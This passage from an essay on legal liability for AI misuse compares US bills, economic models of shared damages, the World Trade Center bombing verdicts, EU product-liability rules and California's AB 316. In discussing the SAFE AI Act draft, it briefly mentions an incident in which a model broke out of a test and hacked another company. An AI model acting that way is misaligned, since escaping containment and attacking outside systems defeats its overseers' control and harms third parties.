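Careless users are better off under the bill. A court would have to dismiss a deployer from the federal suit if the developer is a solvent party to the suit and the deployer neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it. A brokerage that carelessly sent investors a misleading AI-written letter could be dismissed on these grounds. The investors could probably still sue it under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. But in the federal suit, the developer would take the careless user's place, as critics of upstream liability fear.

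The bill is also meant to keep misusers from going around the gatekeeper. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States before offering a system there. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer could be liable in its place, so an American company that hosts a foreign model would have reason to screen its customers. Neither rule would do much about a fraudster who runs a downloaded model at home.

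Other proposals concern harm that nobody intended. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which would make a developer liable if its model did something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. The victim would have to prove that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The grandfather couldn't use this rule, because the fraudster intended the conduct. Developers would also have a reason to prove that the user was at fault, since that would defeat the claim.

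The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is similar in this respect. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would cover a model that broke out of a test and hacked another company, the kind of incident Representative Sara Jacobs cited in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would not cover a model that gave a fraudster the recording he asked for. The sponsors' outline also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and these might reduce misuse indirectly. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's AI agents cause harm, according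 to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill that would add a deterrent by making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, while keeping existing claims such as negligence. It would also void contracts that force others to cover a developer's losses. That protects business customers from unfair terms, but if it applied to individual users too, a company like xAI could no longer rely on its terms of service to make a misuser pay, which would remove part of the deterrent to misuse.

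### What should happen if supporters are right

Once AI companies are liable for misuse, they would probably start checking identities, refusing more requests and closing more accounts. Lawsuits and prosecutions against misusers would probably hold steady or increase, because better records make misusers easier to find. Bars are a fairly close comparison, since many US states make them liable for harm done by drunk customers they served.

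If toolmaker liability adds a second deterrent, total harm should fall most where misusers are anonymous or poor and depend on hosted services. It should fall less where a downloadable model works equally well, and misuse of those models should rise as fraudsters switch to them. Supporters have less reason to expect an improvement among solvent, careless users, who already had assets to lose. If companies respond to liability mainly by rewriting contracts and turning away lawful customers, and fraud continues at the same rate, the second deterrent isn't working.

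## The view that it depends on the user's wealth and the sharing rule

Economists who model liability for other people's wrongs tend to say the effect depends on the user's wealth. If the user could have paid for all the harm himself, making the toolmaker pay part of it reduces what he owes and weakens deterrence. If he could never have paid, the toolmaker's liability relieves him of little and usually reduces harm.

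In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2004) analyze the model closest to the dispute over AI. They ask who should pay when a customer hurts someone else with a product, as when a lawnmower throws a stone into a neighbor's eye or a criminal shoots someone with a gun he bought.

### A model in which both parties can prevent harm

In the model, π(x, y) is the probability that one unit of the product injures a third party. The maker spends x per unit on safety, and the user spends y on care, in money or effort. More spending by either lowers the probability, with diminishing returns. An injury costs the victim D. The user has wealth W available to pay damages, and the maker can always pay what it owes. Makers compete on price, and buyers can see how safe a product is before they buy it.

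Society does best when the total cost of each unit, x + y + π(x, y) × D, is as low as possible and only people who value the product at more than that cost use it.

Suppose a small investment firm uses an AI system to write to its clients. Without precautions, there is a 10% chance each year of a misleading letter that costs investors $1,000,000. The developer can add a filter for $10,000 per customer, which cuts the chance by 4 percentage points. The firm can pay a lawyer $20,000 to review the letters, which cuts it by 5. The filter prevents $40,000 of expected loss and the review prevents $50,000, so both are worth the cost. With both, the chance is 1% and the total cost is $40,000, of which $30,000 is precautions and $10,000 is the remaining expected loss.

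If the firm has $5 million and is the only one liable, it reaches this outcome. It hires the lawyer to save itself $50,000 in expected damages. It also pays $10,000 more for a system with the filter, because the filter saves it $40,000. Competition gives some developer a reason to sell such a system. Since the firm bears the whole $40,000, it uses the system only if the system is worth that much.

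Requiring the developer to share the damages can only make this outcome worse. If a court shifted 70% of the damages to the developer, the review would save the firm $15,000 but cost $20,000, so the firm would drop it. The result depends, however, on whether buyers can judge how safe the product is, which is doubtful for AI systems whose failures often surprise their developers.

### Making the toolmaker pay what the user cannot

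If the firm has only $200,000 and it alone is liable, the review saves it 5% of $200,000, or $10,000, but the lawyer charges $20,000. The filter saves it $8,000 and costs $10,000. The firm buys neither, so the chance of harm stays at 10%, and investors bear most of the expected loss of $100,000. The firm may also use the system when it isn't worth its true cost, because most of that cost falls on other people.

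Hay and Spier show that the best strict liability rule in this situation is residual liability, under which the user pays for the harm up to the limit of its wealth and the maker pays the rest. In the example, the developer would owe up to $800,000. The filter costs $10,000 and cuts expected damages by $32,000 for the developer and $8,000 for the firm, so the developer installs it, and the chance of harm falls to 6%. The developer then has to charge the firm $58,000, which covers the filter and $48,000 in expected damages. The firm also expects to pay $12,000 in damages itself, so it faces a total of $70,000, which equals the cost to society of its use of the system.

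That is still worse than $40,000, because the firm goes without the lawyer. No rule that relies on damages can fix this, since a court can't take money the firm doesn't have.

The order of payment also matters. A firm with $500,000 would hire the lawyer under residual liability, because the review would save it $25,000. If the developer paid everything instead, the review would save the firm nothing, and the firm would skip it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point about AI that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing at stake encourages that party to spend too little on preventing it. This counts equally against shielding developers and letting them pay in the user's place.

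Hay and Spier note that their results would be similar if users had plenty of money but were unlikely to have to pay. A man with $2 million who has a 10% chance of paying $1 million expects to lose $100,000, and will take about as much care as a man who is certain to be caught but owns only $100,000. The case for leaving the user solely liable therefore applies only if he is likely to be found and able to pay.

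### Two cases that reverse the result

Residual liability raises the product's price for every buyer. Hay and Spier show that the results can be very bad when harmless users care more about price than harmful ones do. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine of every hundred buyers harm nobody and would pay up to $12.99. The hundredth would pay up to $310.01, causes $300 of harm and has no money for damages. Neither makers nor users can lower the risk.

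If only users are liable, the product sells for $10, everyone buys it, and the hundred buyers together gain $296.02 after subtracting the harm. Under residual liability, the maker expects to pay $3 per unit in damages and must charge $13. The harmless buyers stop buying because that is a penny more than they will pay. With only the harmful buyer left, the maker has to charge $310, and the total gain falls to one cent.

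When harmful buyers are more sensitive to price than harmless ones, residual liability is always better than user-only liability in this part of the model, because a higher price drives the harmful buyers away faster. Voice cloning probably resembles the opposite case, in which harmless buyers, such as audiobook narrators, are more sensitive to price. But a cloning service, unlike anyone in this example, can also prevent harm.

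The example also counts the harmful buyer's enjoyment as a benefit to society, which is harder to justify when the harm is theft. A thief who takes $300 from his victim gains at most $300, so he wouldn't pay $310 for the tool, and under residual liability nobody would buy it. Whether that is a loss to society depends on how one counts his takings. If his $300 offsets the victim's $300, user-only liability leaves society $286.01 better off, and losing the market forfeits that gain. If his takings count for nothing, user-only liability leaves society $13.99 worse off, and losing the market is a slight improvement. Hay and Spier call the treatment of a criminal's gains debatable and leave it open.

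They do suggest that a court could make the maker pay less than the full shortfall when harmful buyers are the least sensitive to price. The court would need to know a good deal about each group's demand, though, and a smaller payment would weaken the maker's incentive to improve the product.

The other reversal arises when the maker can't tell rich users from poor ones. Under residual liability the maker will probably have to pay for poor users' accidents, so it wants to charge them more, but a poor user can claim to be rich. Makers respond by selling two versions. Poor users buy a reasonably safe product at a price that includes the maker's expected damages. Rich users buy one with far more safety than it needs, which makes it unattractive to anyone who doesn't expect to pay for accidents.

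Among the investment firms, the version for customers with no money would cost $70,000, with $10,000 paying for the filter and $60,000 covering expected damages. Competition would push the price of the version for solvent firms to $70,000 too, all of it spent on safety features, although only the first $10,000 is worth spending. Solvent firms would be better off if only users were liable. Hay and Spier find that residual liability is better when enough users are insolvent, and that user-only liability is better when most can pay. A developer can avoid much of the problem if it can check whether a business customer is solvent or insured, which isn't possible when it sells anonymous accounts.

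### What sharing does to the fraudster's bill

The grandfather's loss of $1,000,000 shows when a shared bill actually reduces deterrence. If the fraudster alone is liable, his expected cost is p × min(W, D). If the law makes him pay only a share s of the damages, it is

p × min(W, sD)

The two differ only when sD is less than W. If a fraudster's share exceeds everything he owns, removing the rest of the debt doesn't benefit him.

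Suppose p is 10% and a court assigns the fraudster 30% of the fault, so his share is $300,000. That percentage is low for a deliberate fraud, which makes the dilution large. A fraudster with $50,000 expects to lose $5,000 whether he owes the full $1,000,000 or only $300,000. For a fraudster with $2 million, the expected loss falls from $100,000 to $30,000. The table also includes a fraudster with $500,000, whose expected loss falls by a smaller amount.

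| User's reachable wealth | User owes everything | User owes 30% | Chance of paying that would restore deterrence | Toolmaker pays everything and nobody pursues the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 10% | $0 |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | 16.7% | $0 |
| $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | 33.3% | $0 |

To restore deterrence, the new chance of paying, q, has to satisfy

q = p × min(W, D) / min(W, sD)

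For a user who could have paid everything, this is p/s. The rich fraudster's chance of paying must rise from 10% to one third, which may be possible if the cloning service keeps records that identify him and hands them over. If his share were below 10%, no increase would be enough, because his chance of paying would have to exceed 100%.

Residual liability leaves the second column of the table unchanged, because the user still pays first. Under joint and several liability, the fraudster owes the grandfather the full amount, but if the service pays and then sues him for contribution, it can recover only his 30% share, so he pays what the third column shows. A contract that makes him cover all the company's losses, like xAI's terms of service, would return him to the second column. If the service pays and doesn't sue, both rich and poor fraudsters pay nothing. This is the only column in which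 the poor fraudster gains anything, and he gains $5,000.

Under a several-only rule, adding defendants weakens deterrence of the rich fraudster further. Hay and Spier ask where the chain of responsibility should stop, noting that Timothy McVeigh built the Oklahoma City bomb from fertilizer and diesel fuel and carried it in a rented truck. If the grandfather could also blame the telephone company and the bank that wired his money, and the rich fraudster's share fell to 15%, the fraudster would expect to lose $15,000. Under residual liability, adding companies to the case would not change what the fraudster owes.

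Juries set these shares, and jurors who know that joint liability lets a victim collect everything from a company that is slightly at fault might invent a little fault for the company. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by telling some of their mock jurors about the rule and showing them how each verdict would change the payments. The estimated effect on the chance of blaming the company was 0.6 percentage points, and the data are consistent with anything from a 6-point fall to a 7-point rise. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability among companies and people who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, partly because users usually have less money than deployers. Victims could then be compensated even when the user is poor, but after contribution a solvent user would still pay only his share.

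The size of the dilution is a poor guide to whether users change their behavior. Cutting a user's liability from $100,000 to $30,000 affects his choice only if he stands to gain an amount between those figures. A firm that saves $60,000 by skipping checks would do them if it had to pay the full $100,000, but skip them if it had to pay only $30,000. A man stealing $1,000,000 would go ahead in both cases. Economists can observe careless people more easily than deliberate wrongdoers, and Carvell, Currie and MacLeod have done so by studying accidental deaths in US states that changed their joint-liability rules.

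### When joint liability keeps both parties careful

The analysis so far has assumed that the toolmaker's conduct does not affect the user's share. Other economists have modeled how each party responds to the other. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, found that several liability rules lead two injurers to take efficient care, assuming courts are fully informed. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, however, concluded that several of the rules common-law courts use to divide damages are inefficient.

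Their model has two firms dumping hazardous waste in one landfill, which may later leak. Suppose both firms are solvent, and a firm has to pay only if it was negligent, meaning that it dumped more than the efficient amount. Under joint and several liability, neither firm will exceed that amount. If only one did, it would have to pay for all the extra harm it caused, which is more than it could gain. If both did, together they would pay for all the extra harm, which exceeds their combined gains, so at least one of them would do better to comply.

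The same reasoning applies to an AI developer and a brokerage. If the developer meets the standard of care, it owes nothing, and the careless brokerage is liable for the full $1,000,000. The brokerage dropped its $150,000 lawyer when a court put 40% of the fault on the developer. If the developer had been careful, the brokerage would have expected to lose the full $200,000, so it would have kept him.

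Under a several-only rule in the landfill model, a careless firm pays for only part of the harm it added, because the court divides the harm by tonnage and nobody can collect the careful firm's portion. This doesn't happen when courts divide damages by fault, because a careful developer has no share of the fault to reduce what the user owes. So under a negligence rule with shares based on fault, a developer's liability weakens the user's deterrence only if the developer was careless too.

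Strict liability, which Weil prefers for AI companies, doesn't offer this protection because a careful developer still pays a share. Kornhauser and Revesz show that it under-deters two firms that dump waste, even when both can pay. Suppose the damage in dollars is the square of the total tons dumped, and each firm pays in proportion to its tonnage. If each dumps 5 tons, the damage is $100 and each pays $50. If one firm increases to 6 tons, the damage rises by $21 to $121, but that firm's payment rises by only $16, to $66. The other firm pays the remaining $5, although it did nothing different. Joint and several liability doesn't help here. Each firm would have the right incentive if it paid for all the harm it added, but at 5 tons each, they would then pay $75 apiece, or $150 for a loss of $100.

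A defendant's expected payment also depends on whether the outcomes of the two defendants' cases are correlated. In the $100 example from Kornhauser and Revesz, each of two equally blameworthy defendants has an even chance of losing and expects to pay $25 under several-only liability. A sole defendant who owed everything would expect to pay $50. Under joint and several liability, each expects to pay $37.50 if the outcomes are independent, because a defendant who loses alone owes the full $100. If the two always win or lose together, each expects to pay only $25. Joint liability therefore preserves more of the user's deterrence when his case is separate from the developer's, for instance when he denies writing the letter and the developer argues that its filter was adequate.

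In *Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors* (1990), Kornhauser and Revesz found that neither rule is always better when firms have limited wealth. When one firm has no money and the other has plenty, joint and several liability is better, because the solvent firm then faces the whole cost of the waste it adds. But if the second firm has only moderate wealth, the extra liability can make it so likely to go bankrupt that it stops taking care as well.

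This could happen to the cloning service that could stop 60 of its customers' 100 frauds by spending $10 million. Suppose it has $20 million and the fraudsters have nothing. Under joint and several liability, it would owe $100 million without screening and $40 million with it. It would lose everything either way, so it wouldn't screen. If it owed only a 20% share, it would lose $20 million without screening and $18 million with it ($10 million for screening and $8 million in damages), so it would screen. A small AI company may thus prevent more fraud when it is liable for less of it, though victims would recover less from it for the frauds that remain.

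### Services that can turn users away

Hay and Spier assume that a maker can't control how people use its product after the sale, an assumption that fits guns and downloadable models. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models an online platform, which resembles a hosted AI service because it can look for harmful customers and block them. The platform charges every business customer the same price per transaction and chooses how much to spend on audits.

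Suppose a service's honest customers each get $20 of value from a use and harm nobody. A harmful customer gets $100 and causes $300 of harm, of which a court can make him pay $30. The service charges $20, the most that honest customers will pay. The harmful customer still gains $50 from each use, so he keeps using the service. If the service isn't liable, it earns $20 from him each time, so it has no reason to spend anything on finding him.

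A harmful customer can be deterred even if he can't pay for all the harm. If a court could make him pay $90, less than a third of the loss, he would be willing to spend at most $10 on the service, and the $20 price would keep him out. The threshold for deterrence in this example is $80, the difference between what harmful and honest customers gain. Hua and Spier find that above a somewhat higher level of user liability, the platform always prefers to set a price that keeps harmful customers out, and its own liability becomes unnecessary.

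Below the wealth threshold, the service has to find the harmful customer, and liability gives it a reason to. Hua and Spier find that the best amount of liability may be less than the full shortfall, which is the harm the customer can't pay for. Blocking him saves society $200, the $300 of harm minus his $100 benefit. It saves the service the damages it would have owed minus the $20 fee it loses. These savings are equal when the service owes $220. If it owed the full $270 shortfall, it would gain $250 from blocking him and would spend too much on audits.

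This discount disappears if the harmful customer is a criminal whose gain shouldn't count. Blocking him then saves society the full $300, and even a service that owed $270 would put slightly too little effort into finding him. The argument for capping a developer's liability below the shortfall therefore applies better to customers whose activity is useful but sometimes harmful than to fraudsters.

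The case for liability is also stronger because the grandfather is a bystander. If customers suffer the harm, can see how carefully a platform audits and fully understand the risk, they pay less to use a dangerous platform, and making it liable adds nothing. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) agree with Weil that the case for liability is strongest when the victims are bystanders. They accept that the wrongdoer is often the least-cost avoider, but he may be anonymous, abroad or without money. In 2020 US prosecutors dropped charges against Russian companies accused of interfering in an election, telling the court that the companies had "no exposure to meaningful punishment in the event of a conviction."

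Spier and Van Loo favor judging a platform by what it could have prevented, because a platform that becomes liable by looking for harm has a reason not to look. They think a fault-based rule could be enough for typical harms that reasonable care would avoid, and that it would produce fewer lawsuits than strict liability.

All of this assumes that the toolmaker's liability doesn't reduce what the user owes. Hua and Spier hold the harmful customer's liability fixed and say the platform's liability is meant to "supplement, not replace" it, and Hay and Spier make the user pay first. Their support for toolmaker liability doesn't extend to a several-only rule that reduces what a solvent user owes.

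### Pursuit, intent and prison

Hay and Spier ignore legal costs and assume that victims recover automatically. In their model, adding a richer defendant cannot lower p, the probability that the user is held liable. The model therefore can't be used to test Solowey's prediction that plaintiffs and agencies would pursue the provider and neglect the user.

The models also treat intentional harm much like carelessness. Hay and Spier argue that their framework covers crimes because a criminal can also take precautions, such as limiting the damage or looking for a job. On that reading, refraining from fraud is a precaution whose cost is the profit the fraudster gives up. But if his gain equals his victim's loss, ordinary damages can never make that precaution worthwhile. If he steals $1,000,000 and has a 50% chance of having to repay it, he still expects to keep $500,000. Only a further penalty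 can make him expect to lose money from the fraud.

Prison is the most important such penalty, and Hay and Spier mention that their model could include it but do not work it through. Let r be the chance of imprisonment and J the amount of money the fraudster would give up to avoid the sentence. His expected cost becomes

p × min(W, sD) + r × J

If r, the chance of prison, is 5% and J, the dollar equivalent of a prison sentence, is $2 million, the threat of prison adds $100,000 to the expected penalty. The fraudster with $50,000 then faces an expected penalty of $105,000 whether or not the service shares the damages. For the fraudster with $2 million, sharing lowers the expected penalty from $200,000 to $130,000, a fall of 35%, compared with 70% when damages were the only penalty. Raising his chance of prison from 5% to 8.5% would make up for his smaller share of the damages. If nobody sued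 him, a 10% chance of prison would produce the same $200,000 expected penalty.

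## What the user still owes in law when the toolmaker is liable

Economists who favor toolmaker liability assume that the user still owes as much as before. American law mostly works that way for people who do harm on purpose, though a handful of states divide the loss so that a deliberate wrongdoer can owe less. Careless users are more likely to owe less, and some proposals would excuse them from liability altogether.

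### Dividing a loss between a careless company and a criminal

Joint and several liability used to be the standard rule in common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia. Barker and Steele, in *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability*, report that only 15 American states still had it in pure form in 2000, and about as many had moved to pure several-only liability. Each group later shrank to eight as most states settled on mixtures. Defendants and their insurers favored the move away from joint and several liability, arguing that plaintiffs pursued rich companies that had little responsibility for the injury.

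These reforms usually don't help someone who deliberately injures another person. In California, Proposition 51 limits what many defendants owe for pain and suffering and other non-economic losses to their share of the fault. An intentional wrongdoer generally can't use that limit, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois explains in *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits*, and he can't reduce what he owes because a third party was careless. Australia made a similar exception when it adopted proportionate liability for financial losses between 2002 and 2005. If the grandfather sued in California, the fraudster would owe him the full $1,000,000 however badly the cloning service had designed its consent check.

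Courts disagree more about what the careless party owes. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law that courts may adopt or ignore. Its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* includes a volume, published in 2000, on apportionment, the division of a loss among the people responsible. Under Section 12, an intentional wrongdoer is jointly and severally liable. Under Section 14, a defendant who failed to protect the victim from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" (a tort is a civil wrong) owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

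Suppose, as before, that a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the fraudster and 70% to the service. Under these two sections, the grandfather could collect the whole $1,000,000 from either of them. But section 14 would apply only if he persuaded the court that the service had a duty to protect strangers from its customers. That duty is much less settled than a landlord's duty to protect visitors.

The usual argument for section 14 is that a careless company shouldn't be able to reduce the damages it owes by pointing to the crime it was supposed to prevent. Otherwise a hotel that left its doors unlocked might owe less the more vicious the intruder was. For this reason, courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have refused to let a careless defendant shift part of the loss to a criminal whose conduct it should have guarded against.

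Indiana's Supreme Court, however, rejected section 14, as reported in Case Clips' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013). The estate of a man named Santelli had sued a property owner, Rahmatullah, for failing to protect Santelli from a criminal named Pryor. An intermediate court had adopted section 14, according to Case Clips (2012), a digest that the state's court administration publishes. Indiana's legislature had defined fault to include intentional acts, and it had abolished both joint liability and contribution in these cases. The justices thought it would be incongruous to charge Rahmatullah for Pryor's share while denying him the right to recover it from Pryor. They cited similar rules in Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota. The Colorado Supreme Court has also held that careless and intentional wrongdoers divide a loss according to fault. Barker and Steele's claim that every American system keeps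 sections 12 and 14 is therefore too strong.

In states like these, the fraudster could owe the grandfather $300,000 instead of $1,000,000 because the service was also at fault. The claim that toolmaker liability reduces what the wrongdoer owes is correct here. Indiana limits this reduction by letting a victim recover all his compensatory damages from an intentional wrongdoer who has been convicted of a crime based on the same evidence.

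The several-only rule causes the reduction, and it also protects the service from paying the fraudster's share. Under Section 14, the service pays much more and the fraudster still owes everything. Critics of toolmaker liability who want each party to pay only for its own fault are therefore asking for the rule that most reduces the criminal's debt.

That reduction may matter little to the criminal himself. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services, Inc.* (2015), an employee of a company that cared for people with disabilities sexually assaulted a young girl, pleaded guilty, and went to prison for fifteen years to life. Her parents sued him, added the company for careless hiring and supervision, and then dropped their claims against him. The Utah Supreme Court agreed with the company that the jury could still assign him part of the fault. The ruling could reduce what the company owed the family,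 but the employee was already in prison and no longer a defendant. The parents' choice to drop him fits Solowey's prediction that private plaintiffs will focus on the defendant who can pay.

### The World Trade Center verdict

On February 26, 1993, terrorists drove a rented van into the public parking garage under the World Trade Center in New York, lit a ten-minute fuse and left. The explosion killed six people and injured more than a thousand. In 1985 a consultant had warned the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public agency that owned the complex, that a bombing attempt was "probable" and that the complex was "highly vulnerable through the parking lot". The agency's planning office had described how a driver could park a vehicle with a time bomb in it and leave by the elevator, and had recommended closing the garage to the public, which would have affected 400 of its 2,000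 spaces. Managers refused, partly because of the inconvenience and the lost revenue.

After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, 648 plaintiffs filed 174 suits. In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority negligent and assigned it 68% of the fault and the bombers 32%. The agency's lawyer responded that "terrorists alone are responsible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Authority Faulted in Trade Center Blast*. The jury foreman pointed to the agency's reports, which had warned of a car bomb.

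The percentage mattered because New York relieves a careless defendant of joint liability only if its share of the fault is 50% or less, and then only for non-economic damages such as pain and suffering. At 68%, the agency could have to pay all the damages. In *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims of the 1993 World Trade*, a column on the case, law professor Sebok (2008) reported that plaintiffs expected the damages to reach as much as $100 million. If the jury had assigned the agency only a third of the fault, and half of that $100 million had been non-economic, the agency would have owed about $67 million. Sebok added that it had no way to obtain contribution from the bombers.

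In *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J.* (2008), the New York Appellate Division upheld a verdict that assigned the Port Authority 68% of the fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The judges wrote that they would have thrown out that figure if the jury had only had to compare how reprehensible the two sides were. But the jury also had to consider how much each side contributed to the harm, and the bombers had relied on a garage that anyone could drive into.

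The court contrasted the case with two in which appeals courts had thrown out verdicts that blamed New York's subway operator more than the criminal. In one, a clerk fell asleep in his booth while a passenger was being attacked. In the other, a train was going about 10 miles an hour too fast to stop when someone pushed a person onto the track. Those were brief lapses by junior employees, while the Port Authority's managers had studied the danger and accepted it. An AI company would look more like the Port Authority if its safety staff had described a particular fraud in advance and its managers had rejected the fix to protect sales.

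The agency also wanted to argue that the bombers would have carried out a similar attack some other way. The judges noted that the head of the planning office had essentially conceded that the recommended precautions would have deterred these bombers, who were not suicidal. They said that even proof of a similar attack would not have excused the agency, because the victims were suing over the bombing that happened. By the same reasoning, a cloning service couldn't defend itself by showing that the fraudster might have used a competitor's tool, though lawmakers still have to consider that fraudsters may switch tools.

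The bombers' punishment had been settled years before the verdict. Judge Kevin Duffy sentenced four of them to 240 years each after their convictions in 1994. In 1998 he sentenced Ramzi Yousef, who planned the attack, to life plus 240 years, and ordered him to pay a $4.5 million fine and $250 million in restitution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bomb Plot Architect Gets Life Term*. Eyad Ismoil, who drove the van, was sentenced to 240 years and ordered to pay $10 million in restitution. Duffy told him this was to ensure that he would "never make a dime out of this", as CBS News reported in *Terrorist Gets 240 Years In Jail*.

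Courts have since shortened several of the sentences, but for reasons unrelated to the civil case. According to KSTP's *4 men convicted in 1993 WTC bombing have had sentences cut* (2021), four of the men won reductions because a US Supreme Court ruling undermined part of their convictions. None of the four could leave prison before age 96.

The 32% figure didn't cap the bombers' civil liability either. New York excludes intentional wrongdoers from its limit on joint liability, so any victim who found money belonging to the bombers could have claimed the full loss from them. The appeals court rejected the idea that the verdict was "absolving the terrorists". Sebok had some sympathy with the agency's complaint about the verdict's message, because New York's threshold is meant to make only the worst wrongdoer pay all the damages for pain and suffering. A jury that puts a careless landlord above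 the threshold and the bombers below it seems to be ranking the landlord as the worse wrongdoer.

In *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig.* (2011), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed the judgment by four votes to three. The majority held that the agency's security planning was a form of police protection, and that public bodies are immune from negligence suits over such discretionary decisions. It noted that some of the reports had rated the garage as low risk, and that the agency had put its police where it thought the danger was greater. The dissenters replied that any commercial landlord would provide a staffed ticket booth or a barrier. The majority didn't rule on the 68% figure. Judge Carmen Ciparick, who would have let it stand, wrote that the jury's task "was not to assign moral blame".

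One plaintiff, Antonio Ruiz, lost an award of $824,100.06 because of the reversal, and the agency later asked a trial judge to set aside another victim's judgment. A private AI company couldn't claim this immunity.

For the plaintiffs still in court, the agency went from being liable for the whole loss to owing nothing, and the bombers' sentences stayed the same. A civil jury's division of fault doesn't set a criminal's punishment. The case is weaker evidence on whether a rich defendant distracts the police, because the FBI had caught the bombers long before the verdict, and most fraudsters don't face such a large investigation.

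A criminal court can also order a defendant to repay the victim's full loss after a civil court has divided it. In federal fraud cases, judges generally have to do so, whatever the defendant can afford. If someone else has already compensated the victim, the judge can direct the repayment to that person or company. If the service paid the grandfather $1,000,000 and the fraudster was then convicted, the fraudster could owe the service the whole sum, although a civil claim for contribution would have recovered only his 30% share.

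### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union has adopted something close to section 14 for defective products. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must write the directive into national law by December 9 of that year. Under one of its introductory paragraphs, developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes.

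Under the directive, a victim can make any one of several liable companies pay the whole loss. A company can't reduce what it owes even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage, though a court may reduce the award for the victim's own fault. The company that pays can pursue other liable companies under national law. The directive leaves in place national rules on recovering money from third parties, and the victim keeps any claim that doesn't depend on the product being defective.

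Suppose an attacker hijacks a badly secured household robot and makes it injure its owner. The manufacturer would owe the owner full compensation, and the attacker would still be liable to the owner under ordinary national law. The country's law would also determine whether the manufacturer could recover all or only part of that compensation from the attacker.

The directive, however, would give the grandfather little help. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as money wired to a fraudster. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so the makers of some downloadable models would owe nothing under it. A business that substantially modified and sold such a model could count as the manufacturer of the new version.

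One provision could make misusers easier to find. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect confidential information. For a hosted AI service, that evidence might include records of the account used to cause the harm.

### Blaming the machine in California

California has also addressed attempts to avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. Under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

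The legislature was mostly acting preemptively. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this argument. It gave the example of Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that AB 316 would keep companies from presenting any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that someone else was at fault. In September 2025 the state Senate amended the bill to protect other defenses. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, lets defendants present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, and on the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

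The cloning service could therefore still argue that the fraudster caused the loss, or that it couldn't have foreseen what he did. The fraudster could point to the service's useless consent check, but under California's rule on intentional wrongs that wouldn't reduce what he owes. A careless brokerage wouldn't gain much by blaming the developer if its investors lost only money, because Proposition 51 leaves defendants jointly liable for economic losses. The brokerage would owe its investors the full loss and could then ask the developer to contribute.

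The law may even increase the blame that falls on careless users. In a mock-jury experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, some jurors who could no longer blame the AI gave part of its share of the blame to the user. Assembly Bill 316 doesn't specify where that share should go.

### Rules that do replace the user

Pearson's *Whodunit?*, a 2026 article in the Arizona State Law Journal, proposes a "negligence shield" under which AI users who were only careless would owe nothing. He imagines an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a slander that an AI system invented. To win a lawsuit against the blogger, the victim would have to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the blogger thought of the danger and ignored it.

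The shield would not protect users who had technical knowledge of AI, had already seen the same model do similar harm, or deliberately chose a tool obviously designed to be dangerous, such as an AI pornography generator. Where the shield applies, the company that brought the model to market would be liable instead of the careless user. Pearson argues that this company can prevent accidents at the lowest cost because it can filter out the particular requests that cause trouble, while a nervous user who doesn't understand the system would also avoid many harmless uses.

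That is nearly the opposite of Solowey's view that the customer is the cheapest avoider. Pearson is thinking of an amateur with a blog, and Solowey's strongest case is a brokerage with a compliance team, so each may be right about his own example. But Pearson's shield isn't limited to amateurs. If it covered the brokerage in the earlier example, the firm would owe nothing for misleading letters and would stop paying a lawyer to check its letters. It would also have a reason to keep its staff from gaining technical knowledge, because that knowledge removes the protection.

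Pearson suggests that companies could make new users take a tutorial that would teach them enough to lose the shield. But if every company did that, the shield would protect hardly anyone.

Pearson's proposal would keep people who deliberately misuse AI fully liable. Pearson compares developers to gun makers and would not hold them liable for malicious use, so the grandfather could sue only the fraudster.

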